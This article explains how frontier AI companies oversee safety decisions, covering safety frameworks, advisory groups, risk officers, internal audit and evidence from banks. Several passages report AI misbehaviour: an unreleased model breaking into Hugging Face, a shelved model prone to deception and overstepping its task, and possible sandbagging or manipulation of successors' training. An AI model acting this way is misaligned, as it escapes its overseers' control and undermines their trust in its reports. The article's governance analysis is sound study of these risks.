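# Oversight of Safety Decisions at Frontier AI Companies

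## What counts as oversight of a safety decision

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has to judge whether a new model could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies mostly make this judgement themselves. Oversight of safety decisions is the part of corporate governance concerned with who else checks that judgement, from risk officers and boards inside the company to auditors and regulators outside it.

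In a typical safety decision, a company has finished training a model and wants to release it next month. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards before it releases a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The model does well on the biology tests, but nobody is sure that it would be of real help in a laboratory. The stronger safeguards would take time and block some legitimate users. Someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether to release it.

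The uncertainty in this example resembles a case that Anthropic (2026) described in a February post about its own policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Another company with the same results could have gone ahead without them.

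### Safety decisions and safety frameworks

A safety decision is a choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or halt a model, or to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Internal use is easy to overlook because it involves no customers, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that a model used heavily inside an AI developer could get the chance to manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety.

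Smaller choices, such as which tests to run and how to interpret the results, come before the final sign-off. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that a developer might not test for a certain capability. A reviewer who sees only the sign-off will probably never find out.

Most leading developers now set out how they will make these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, the first dating from September 2023. Most frameworks are built around a rule that if tests show a model has reached a given capability level, the company must add specified protections. Nine of the twelve include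 conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development.

Anthropic gives several reasons for publishing rules that can delay its own products. It wanted the policy to make its growing staff treat safeguards as launch requirements, and it hoped that competitors would copy the idea and that the policies would eventually inform law. Both hopes have partly come true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Public pledges added pressure. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, although METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, still listed some signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having no framework in late 2025.

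A framework leaves open who checks the company. The company writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and can revise the text (Anthropic's has gone through nine versions in under three years). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for overseeing how management does it. The frameworks usually name an officer or group to manage the risk, and only some of them hint at an oversight function. The gap remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that even the fuller, updated frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The nonprofit SaferAI was harsher, scoring twelve frameworks between 8%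 and 34% in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Deciding, advising, overseeing and auditing

People often use "oversight" for four different activities. In the release example, suppose the chief executive decides whether to release the model. A safety researcher who reads the test results and recommends waiting is advising, and the chief executive can ignore the recommendation. A body that can demand those results itself and send the model back for more testing is overseeing. An auditor who checks three months later whether the company ran every test its framework requires is auditing the process.

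Such an audit often covers only procedural compliance, meaning whether the company followed its own written steps, and not whether those steps keep risk low. A company that has released a dangerous model can therefore pass the audit.

Oversight, then, is review of a safety decision by people who did not make it and who can demand information and change the outcome. Four questions show whether an arrangement qualifies:

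- Independence: do the reviewers report to the people whose decision they are reviewing, or depend on them for their pay or their position? If so, they are not independent.
- Access to information: can they get the full test results and talk to the testers without going through the decision-makers?
- Authority: can they delay, restrict or stop the release, or only object to it?
- Competence: do they understand the evidence well enough to notice when it is weak?

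Suppose a company requires three outside directors to approve the release of any model near a threshold. The chief executive cannot remove them or set their fees. They have a small technical staff, who receive the complete test records and interview the testers, including those who disagreed with the conclusion. The directors can refuse approval and delay the release until they are satisfied. This arrangement meets all four criteria, and would still meet them if the directors approved the model at their first meeting.

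Another company might have a safety council made up of its best researchers. The chief executive picks the members and can overrule them without telling anyone, and the team that built the model writes their briefing. This council provides advice, which may be excellent, but not oversight. It probably understands the model better than the three directors do, but it fails every criterion except competence.

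The Society for Corporate Governance, whose members are corporate secretaries and company lawyers, argues against this kind of checklist. Its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) says an assurance function should not be called insufficiently independent solely because it lacks one or more elements of independence. That seems reasonable for matters of degree, since an auditor can report to the board and still follow ordinary staff policies. It is much less convincing where one of the four is missing altogether. For example, reviewers with no information of their own can only approve or reject the decision-makers' account of events.

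OpenAI's board is a cautionary case. In November 2023 it used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. After an outcry, several of them had to resign. Schuett warns that many details never became public, so it is hard to know what better information would have changed.

An oversight body can also gain powers piecemeal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, the right to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These rights help the trust find out more, but they do not by themselves let it stop a release.

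### The Three Lines Model

Large companies in other industries also had to divide up these jobs, and most of them use the Three Lines Model. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional association for auditors who work inside organisations. The model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). It became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors started to recommend it.

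In the model, the board sits above the lines. It decides how much risk the company may take and delegates money and authority to management, which contains the first two lines. The first line makes and delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who help the first line with those risks, monitor how it handles them and challenge it when they think it is wrong.

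The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company that tests whether risk management works and reports to the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head without management present. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from all three lines. The three lines work at the same time rather than in sequence.

The senior risk officer then reports to the board on how large the risk is and what management is doing about it. The head of internal audit separately tells the board how far it can trust that account.

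On July 8, 2026, the IIA issued a new statement of the Three Lines Model that kept the model's structure. The IIA lists the document among its *Statements of Position* and addresses it mainly to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes more discussion of accountability and coordination around an unchanged core. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk software company, also finds no material difference from the 2020 version.

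For a generic AI company facing the release decision above, the roles would fall out roughly as follows.

| Place in the model | Who this would be | What they do about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Directors, perhaps through a risk committee | Set the limit on acceptable risk; can stop the release |
| First line | Research and product leads, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer | Build and test the model, add safeguards, propose release |
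| Second line | An executive risk officer and staff | Question the test results and the reading of the threshold before the decision is final |
| Third line | Internal audit | Check whether the testing and the questioning work as the board believes |
| Outside the company | External auditors and regulators | Verify the company's claims; regulators may enforce legal duties |

Job titles don't reliably show which line a team belongs to. A "safety team" that builds a model's safeguards and runs its tests is doing first-line work. If the same team then reviews whether the safeguards are adequate, it is reviewing its own work. The IIA allows companies to blend first- and second-line roles, so an AI company could fully follow the IIA's model and still have very little separation between building safeguards and reviewing them.

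No single internal role provides good oversight alone. The IIA accepts that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is independent, but it keeps that independence by staying out of management's decisions, so it cannot block a release. The board can block one, but outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. In this model the board is responsible for oversight, and it can oversee well only if the second and third lines challenge management and provide reliable information.

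### The case for separate reviewers and the case against

The main reason for oversight is that those who gain from a release should not be the only judges of its risk. A launch brings revenue and standing to the company and the people who built the model, while much of the harm from a catastrophic mistake would fall on outsiders. Schuett argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and that researchers may play down worrying results without realizing it. When the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology results, someone who wants to release the model can find reasons to do so in good faith.

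Companies also have selfish reasons for caution. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, or about $100 billion in value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Investors could see that embarrassment at once, but a small chance of a disaster some years away puts much less pressure on a share price. Self-interest therefore probably protects least against the severe risks that the frameworks cover.

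The opposing view is that safety expertise lies with the people who build the models. They know what a test actually measures and how the model behaves when someone tests its limits, and a separate checker may know too little to add anything. The record in banking gives this some support. Schuett collects criticisms that second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the first line, and that they might not realise they were seeing only what the first line chose to show them. AI companies would find these roles even harder to staff, because few people know both frontier AI and internal audit. A much-quoted complaint about the three lines model is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Extra layers also take time and can create false confidence.

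Much of this objection is a reason to find better reviewers. A reviewer can ask which tests the team skipped, or whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results, without being able to build the model. Technical work can also be given to a separate team, which Schuett notes may test a model before deployment with prompts that its developers have not had access to. The objection is strongest where the evidence doesn't settle the question. If only a handful of people can interpret a strange laboratory result, and all of them worked on the model, an outside reviewer can either trust them or insist on caution without being able to say exactly why.

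The case for separation rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because experience elsewhere does not settle the dispute. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of the 14,518 respondents said their organisation followed the Three Lines Model, but in 2022 Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Scandals at companies that had adopted it do little to show that it fails, since those companies may have implemented it badly.

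At least one developer accepts much of that reasoning. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It suggests that, until governments arrange this, auditors and standards bodies could review such arguments under voluntary schemes.

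## Risk officers and committees inside management

Much of the questioning of a safety decision has to happen inside management, because employees see the test results while they can still change the plan. The Three Lines Model assigns this work to the second line. AI companies' safety frameworks describe officers, committees and procedures for doing it, and several of these make decisions as well as challenge them.

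SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the written commitments of twelve companies from 0% to 100%. A score of 0% for a role means that the framework does not describe it, although someone at the company may still be doing the job. Ten companies scored 50% or more for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging that decision.

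### Six parts of internal risk management

The parts rely on different inputs and tend to fail in different ways. The last column gives the highest score SaferAI awarded to any company.

| Part | What it receives | What it does and produces | How it can fail | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Responsibility for a particular risk, with staff and test results | Manages the risk daily; proposes safeguards | The owner also has a launch to deliver | Microsoft, 75% |
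| Management risk committee | Reports from risk owners | Weighs risks across teams; records decisions | Members defer to the most senior person | G42, 90% |
| Executive risk officer | The same reports, plus access to the chief executive and board | Forms a separate view of the risk and argues for it | The officer is too junior, or helped make the decision | Anthropic, 75% |
| Advisory committee | Evidence about one decision | Reviews it and writes a recommendation | Executives ignore or bypass it | OpenAI, 90% |
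| Central risk function | Data on tests, incidents and safeguards from every team | Keeps one record of all the risks; reports on them regularly | It has too few staff, or collects forms that nobody uses | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Escalation procedure | A warning from a monitoring system or an employee | Sets who must hear of it, how fast, and who can stop work | The triggers are vague, or staff keep quiet | NVIDIA, 75% |

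In the biology example, the head of the model team might own the risk and propose release. The central risk function could point out that another team had treated a similar test result as a reason to wait. The executive risk officer would then argue for a delay, and the management risk committee would have to answer that argument before approving anything. If a tester found a serious problem the night before launch, the escalation procedure would determine whether the right person heard about it.

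Few companies promise to have an executive risk officer, a management risk committee or a central risk function, and the median score for each was 0%. NVIDIA scored 50% for a central risk function because it referred to teams that manage risk and can intervene, though it did not say exactly what they do.

OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, did part of a central function's work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains. Whether the team still exists matters because a committee that meets to review reports depends on permanent staff to write good ones.

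Escalation is easier to practise than most of these jobs. NVIDIA earned its 75% partly by committing to regular safety drills. OpenAI, by contrast, decided in April 2025 to prioritise continuous attempts to break its own safeguards over drills. Those attempts can reveal technical weaknesses, but they don't necessarily show whether an engineer would know whom to call, or whether that person would stop a profitable product.

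### A release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group dates back to the beta framework of December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The group's rules are in version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate framework to meet legal requirements, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The company announced a rewrite in August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still applies the Preparedness Framework to a new model.

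Suppose OpenAI had built the model in the biology example. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and the group decides unclear cases. Staff run automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance, then record the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report.

The group reads the report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is too thin. In the last case, it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts. The group considers how reliable the tests are as well as their scores. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document from May, the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI would probably apply the same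 caution to the biology model.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model over its "High" biology threshold, meaning one that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Staff describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, such as limiting access to trusted users.

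All its recommendations go to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group has good access to information. It can demand further tests and seek independent expert opinions, and OpenAI commits to recording the group's reasoning. It has much less independence. Its members are company leaders, and OpenAI's leadership appoints them and their chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership could remove a persistent objector by not reappointing them. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This probably makes the advice more practical, but it also makes the group responsible for limiting the disruption its own objections cause.

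The process can miss a model that nobody thinks is dangerous. Before a release is planned, OpenAI applies the framework to a model in development if it forecasts a possible severe risk. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same kind of mistake could keep a model from reaching the advisory group, whose review during development depends on OpenAI's forecasts.

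OpenAI responded to a model's break-in at another company by pausing one kind of training for about two weeks, putting its largest training run on hold and making new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing those runs need. Management was therefore willing to slow its own work, but only after the break-in.

OpenAI was also late in updating the framework. Version 2 sets a "Critical" level for capabilities that create a new kind of severe threat, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level. By the time it announced the rewrite, it already had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and two weeks later it concluded that Astra had.

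### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives much of this work to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that earned the company a score of 75% for having an executive risk officer. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for similar roles, and the other eight companies scored 0%.

In the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and the officer receive a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report. They reach their conclusions, seek feedback, and share their decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release goes ahead. The officer's duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy has enough resources. Staff can tell the officer anonymously if they think Anthropic has broken the policy, and complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a director.

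Anthropic has since revised the policy, reaching version 3.4 in 2026, so the 75% figure describes an older version. The revisions also affect how much an officer can do, because an officer can object to a release more forcefully when the policy plainly forbids it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse version 3.0's weakening of the pause commitments.

SaferAI could not tell whether the officer belongs to the first or second line. The listed duties suggest both, which raises the question of whether someone who approves releases can also challenge them.

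The argument for combining the jobs is that nobody can ignore an officer whose signature they need. If a release requires approval from both the chief executive and the officer, the officer has a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. A reviewer with a veto may also get better answers from a product team, because the team has to satisfy the reviewer, not just listen.

An officer who approves a model may later have to investigate their own judgement. Suppose the officer approves the biology model, and two months later a researcher reports that the tests missed an important capability. The officer may have spent weeks negotiating the safeguards with the product team, and acknowledging the error would mean admitting that they approved an unsafe release. Sending complaints about the officer to a director helps with misconduct, but someone who notices an honest mistake may not see it as misconduct,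 and so may not report it to the director.

The officer's other job also matters. In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post. Someone in his position understands the evidence very well and may find it easier than a hired risk manager to refuse the chief executive. But a chief science officer leads the research that produces the models, which is first-line work.

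An approving officer can still challenge release decisions effectively if they don't help build the models and someone else reviews their approvals afterwards. Unless both conditions hold, the officer's approval is better understood as a second management signature. It may well stop some bad releases, since two people have to be wrong instead of one, but it is not the separate review that the second line is supposed to provide.

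### G42, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for its management risk committee. The next highest score was Meta's 25%. G42's committee consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. G42 calls it the Frontier AI Governance Board, but it is not a board of directors.

Judging by those titles, no member appears to be responsible for building or selling models, which gives the committee some distance from the people it reviews. G42 commits to sending it detailed capability test results at least every six months, but a committee that saw results only twice a year could miss several releases. SaferAI scored the committee 50% as a challenge function because it plausibly advises and challenges management. But its four members are themselves managers, and even if they decide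 carefully, there may be nobody above them who questions the decision.

The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make it harder to tell who would object. Google DeepMind scored at least 50% for explaining how it makes release decisions, but 0% for an executive risk officer and 0% for a management risk committee. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and settle who has the authority to decide.

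Meta scored 25% for mentioning a specific leadership team. It also scored 25% for challenge, because it consults outside experts where it considers them relevant. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed framework in 2026, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Escalation depends on employees being willing to report bad news, so these practices could undermine even a well-written procedure.

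At xAI, warnings are only weakly connected to decisions. The company scored 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. It scored 50% for its incident procedures, even though it keeps discretion over each step. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Google and Meta have long-established legal and compliance departments, which probably do some reviewing that the companies' frameworks don't describe. Outsiders cannot tell whether those reviewers see the results of dangerous-capability tests, or what happens when they object to a launch.

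### Who has the last word

OpenAI's framework allows leadership to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Under this clause, leadership might either read the group's recommendation, disagree and release the model anyway, or decide before the group has finished its review or without asking for one. SaferAI noted the clause when it gave OpenAI 50% for its challenge function, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group.

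Companies have good reasons to leave the final decision with executives. A chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, including the harm that delay can cause. For example, a model that finds security flaws might help defenders as well as attackers, and an advisory group that looks only at severe risks could give too little weight to the benefit for defenders. It is also easier to hold one person responsible than a committee.

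A veto would also make the advisory group's members jointly responsible for every release, so the company would need someone else to challenge release decisions. Executives would have a stronger reason to appoint agreeable members. A group that can only recommend may be more willing to give an unwelcome opinion, because the opinion does not by itself block a launch.

Some safety decisions also need to be made quickly. If OpenAI learned that criminals were using one of its models in a large attack, its chief executive should not have to wait for a committee before withdrawing the model.

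These arguments are much better reasons to let an executive overrule the group than to let one bypass it. An executive can take final responsibility and still be required to read the group's objections first. The need for speed mostly justifies letting an executive restrict a model alone, and gives little reason to release one early. The framework already has a fast track for urgent reports to the group, which further weakens the case for skipping its advice.

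Even without the override, the group would not be independent as long as leadership chose its members. The lack of a public record is probably a more immediate problem. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary and publishes its reasons for major deployments. But the framework does not specifically require OpenAI to disclose that leadership overruled or bypassed the group, so outsiders cannot count how often this happens or check whether the group's warnings proved right.

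### Two cases that tested internal review

In 2022 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint safety board to review major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. He said he had heard this from others at the company. Microsoft at first denied using the model. It later acknowledged that it had run small tests in its Bing search engine with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

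Microsoft's admission makes the central claim fairly credible because it went against the company's interest. The staff involved may have seen a small trial as routine product testing, and the admission does not establish that anyone deliberately evaded the board. The case shows how a company can miss a review without anyone overruling the reviewers. The joint board had formal authority, but another company's product team could give users access to the model, and apparently no technical barrier stopped it from doing so without the board's approval.

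OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case. The model was due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

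Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports the reasons Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave for scrapping the model. It had done poorly on tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a planned launch at a leading company. The press reports add little independent support for the reasons given, which come from an OpenAI executive describing OpenAI's own tests. The reasons are plausible, since a company gains little by announcing that its new model is deceptive, except perhaps some reputation for caution.

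The case is weaker evidence that the challenge function works. If leadership agreed with the testers from the start, nobody had to persuade it. Paying customers would also dislike a coding agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe for everyone else. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

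Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection seems right that such decisions depend on goodwill, because the OpenAI executives who shelved this model could also have released it, subject to the board.

### Evidence from banks

Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether a strong risk officer makes a difference, because many had one before the financial crisis and their losses are public. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied around seventy large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index drew on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how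 experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better operating results and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower exposure to extreme losses and higher returns on assets the next year.

The main doubt is whether powerful risk officers cause banks to lend more carefully. A bank that is already cautious may both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend carefully. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but risk officers weren't assigned to banks at random. Their index also combines the officer's standing with the quality of the board committee, so it can't show what an officer would achieve with a passive board.

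Reporting lines seem to matter as well. In a 2012 study of banks in the crisis, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or others. This result also doesn't establish cause, and profits are an imperfect measure of safety. Still, it gives some reason to worry about OpenAI's advisory group, whose recommendations go to the leadership that appoints it.

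Other evidence is less favourable to risk officers. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017) found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers later held more of the new and risky derivatives. It suggests that the officers saw their job partly as making risk profitable, and that other executives became less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

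These findings can both be true, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk function had, while Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after a risk officer was appointed. Appointing one may do little good, or even some harm, if the officer lacks the rank to refuse a launch or sees the job as making launches possible. An AI company could therefore create such a post and raise its SaferAI score without lowering its risk.

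The comparison with banks is limited because bank risk officers can learn from long records of loan defaults, and reckless lending usually costs the bank itself money. An AI risk officer has to judge harms that may never have happened before and that would fall mostly on outsiders. The bank studies reasonably support giving a risk officer high rank, good pay and direct access to the board, but they give much less reason to expect that the officer will recognise a dangerous model.

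## Internal audit

Internal audit, the third line in the Three Lines Model, helps a board decide how much of a risk officer's account to believe. It tests the work of both the teams that build AI models and the people who challenge those teams.

AI researchers often use "internal audit" loosely, to mean any check a company carries out on its own systems. Schuett uses it in the corporate governance sense, to mean a permanent function that serves the board. A company can run many checks on its own models and still have no one who tells the directors whether those checks work.

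### How an audit works

Internal audit begins with a charter in which the board sets out what the auditors may examine and whom they answer to. The head of the team, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board or its audit committee. Under professional standards, the auditors should have access to all the records, systems and staff they need.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the remaining steps with an invented AI company. The company's auditors begin with a register that rates each risk by likelihood and impact. Theft of a model by a foreign state and use of a model in a catastrophic cyberattack each score 15, while misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. The auditors trace how the cyberattack could happen and ask what should stop it at each step. Their answers include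 the tests that detect dangerous skills, the filters that block harmful output and the decision to release the model. Each of these becomes a candidate for an audit.

The chief audit executive then draws up a plan, usually for the next twelve months, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The sample plan allows 100 days for auditing the tests of cyber capabilities, 100 for the filters and 80 for incident response, a total of 280 days, which is slightly more than one full-time auditor could work in a year. A real plan would cover more, but this suggests that money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

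During fieldwork, the auditors interview staff, read records and test the controls. They check whether each control would reduce the risk if everyone followed it, and whether people follow it.

In the example, the auditors find that the company's incident logs keep too little of users' conversations, and that routine deletion removed important data before anyone could investigate. They rate the problem as medium and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer. Management replies with a plan, a deadline and a named owner. Before closing the finding, the auditors ask for evidence that the problem has been fixed. If managers refuse or keep missing the deadline, the auditors can't force them to act, but they can tell the board.

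Other teams do work that sounds similar. For the model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the jobs would divide as follows.

| Activity | What the team tries to find out | Who usually receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What the model can do | The model team and whoever decides on release |
| Red teaming | Whether a determined attacker can get past the safeguards | The team that builds the safeguards |
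| Compliance | Whether staff followed the law and company policy | Management |
| Internal audit | Whether the other three would catch a serious problem, and whether management acts when they do | The board |

A compliance team may find the same faults as an audit team, but the head of compliance reports to an executive, who can decide not to tell the directors about those faults.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is closer in purpose to an audit team. It runs experiments to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, and Schuett suggests that technically skilled auditors could do similar work. However, the team's scope is narrower than that of an internal audit function, which would also examine security, release decisions and the flow of information to the board.

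### Schuett's argument

Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit because their risk assessments probably contain mistakes that nobody is assigned to find. The methods are new and many of the risks have no track record. Based on public information in 2024, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function.

Much of the argument concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. Auditors could examine how staff chose the tests and compare them with those other developers run. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would help decision-makers judge how well laboratory results predict behaviour in the real world. They could also check whether a model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

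Auditors could also check how the company applies its safety framework, since staff might follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and read internal documents to find out. The directors would then have a source of information besides the executives they supervise.

Schuett also proposes that internal audit receive complaints from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The auditors could take the complaint to the board without the details leaving the company, which matters if the details are dangerous. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. Reporting through the auditors would help much less if the complaint were about the board.

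Schuett concedes three limits:

- Auditors cause friction. Researchers may find them bureaucratic, or resist them for fear of having their own mistakes exposed. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks that auditors would plausibly have found flaws in it, which could have added weeks or months.
- Executives can capture the auditors. The reporting line may be perfect on paper while senior managers exert influence informally, so Schuett wants outside auditors as well.
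- The benefits depend on who does the work. A team that can't recognise a bad risk assessment, or doesn't want to, adds very little.

Delay seems the least troubling of these concerns. Auditors are there to delay a launch when the flaws are serious. Holding one up over trivial points would be a real problem, but auditors usually can't hold up anything without persuading the board.

Schuett would also let auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations, but this fits badly with Schuett's other suggestions. It is close to the second line's job and would draw auditors into decisions they may later have to judge. It would be better for auditors to watch these meetings without taking part, and later check whether the risk officer's objections made any difference.

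Schuett's case for internal audit is entirely about what it could do. Schuett leaves the question of how well it works at an AI developer to future research, which can begin only once a developer has tried it.

### A design for an AI company

Gomez and colleagues, who wrote their paper through a programme at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, address the practical questions that Schuett left open. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels.

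An audit of the model checks, for example, whether the company's tests reveal what the model can do. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as monitoring, incident response and protection against theft. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills for this work. An audit of governance looks at who made a decision, what they knew and whether anyone could object.

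Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest, but they can miss technical problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had failed to fix known security holes. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining the levels of audit. This seems essential for a release decision, since people in a well-run meeting can approve a dangerous model if the test results they see are wrong.

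Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with an in-house team, an outside firm or a mixture of the two. In-house auditors know the company and can work within its security perimeter, but outsiders may see them as the company checking its own work. An outside firm can start quickly and may look more independent, although that independence is doubtful if it also sells the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. Anyone who moves from a safety team should also wait before auditing controls they helped design.

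A company can change its internal audit arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Deciding how often to audit is difficult. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit's findings could be three models old. Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing the audit plan at set intervals, such as every quarter, and adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Auditing everything more often would take safety staff away from their work.

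Auditors' access largely determines what they can conclude. If they see only policies and procedures, they can judge whether a control looks sensible, but they need interviews, incident records and internal messages to learn whether people use it. Gomez and colleagues cite the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which audits found that staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures.

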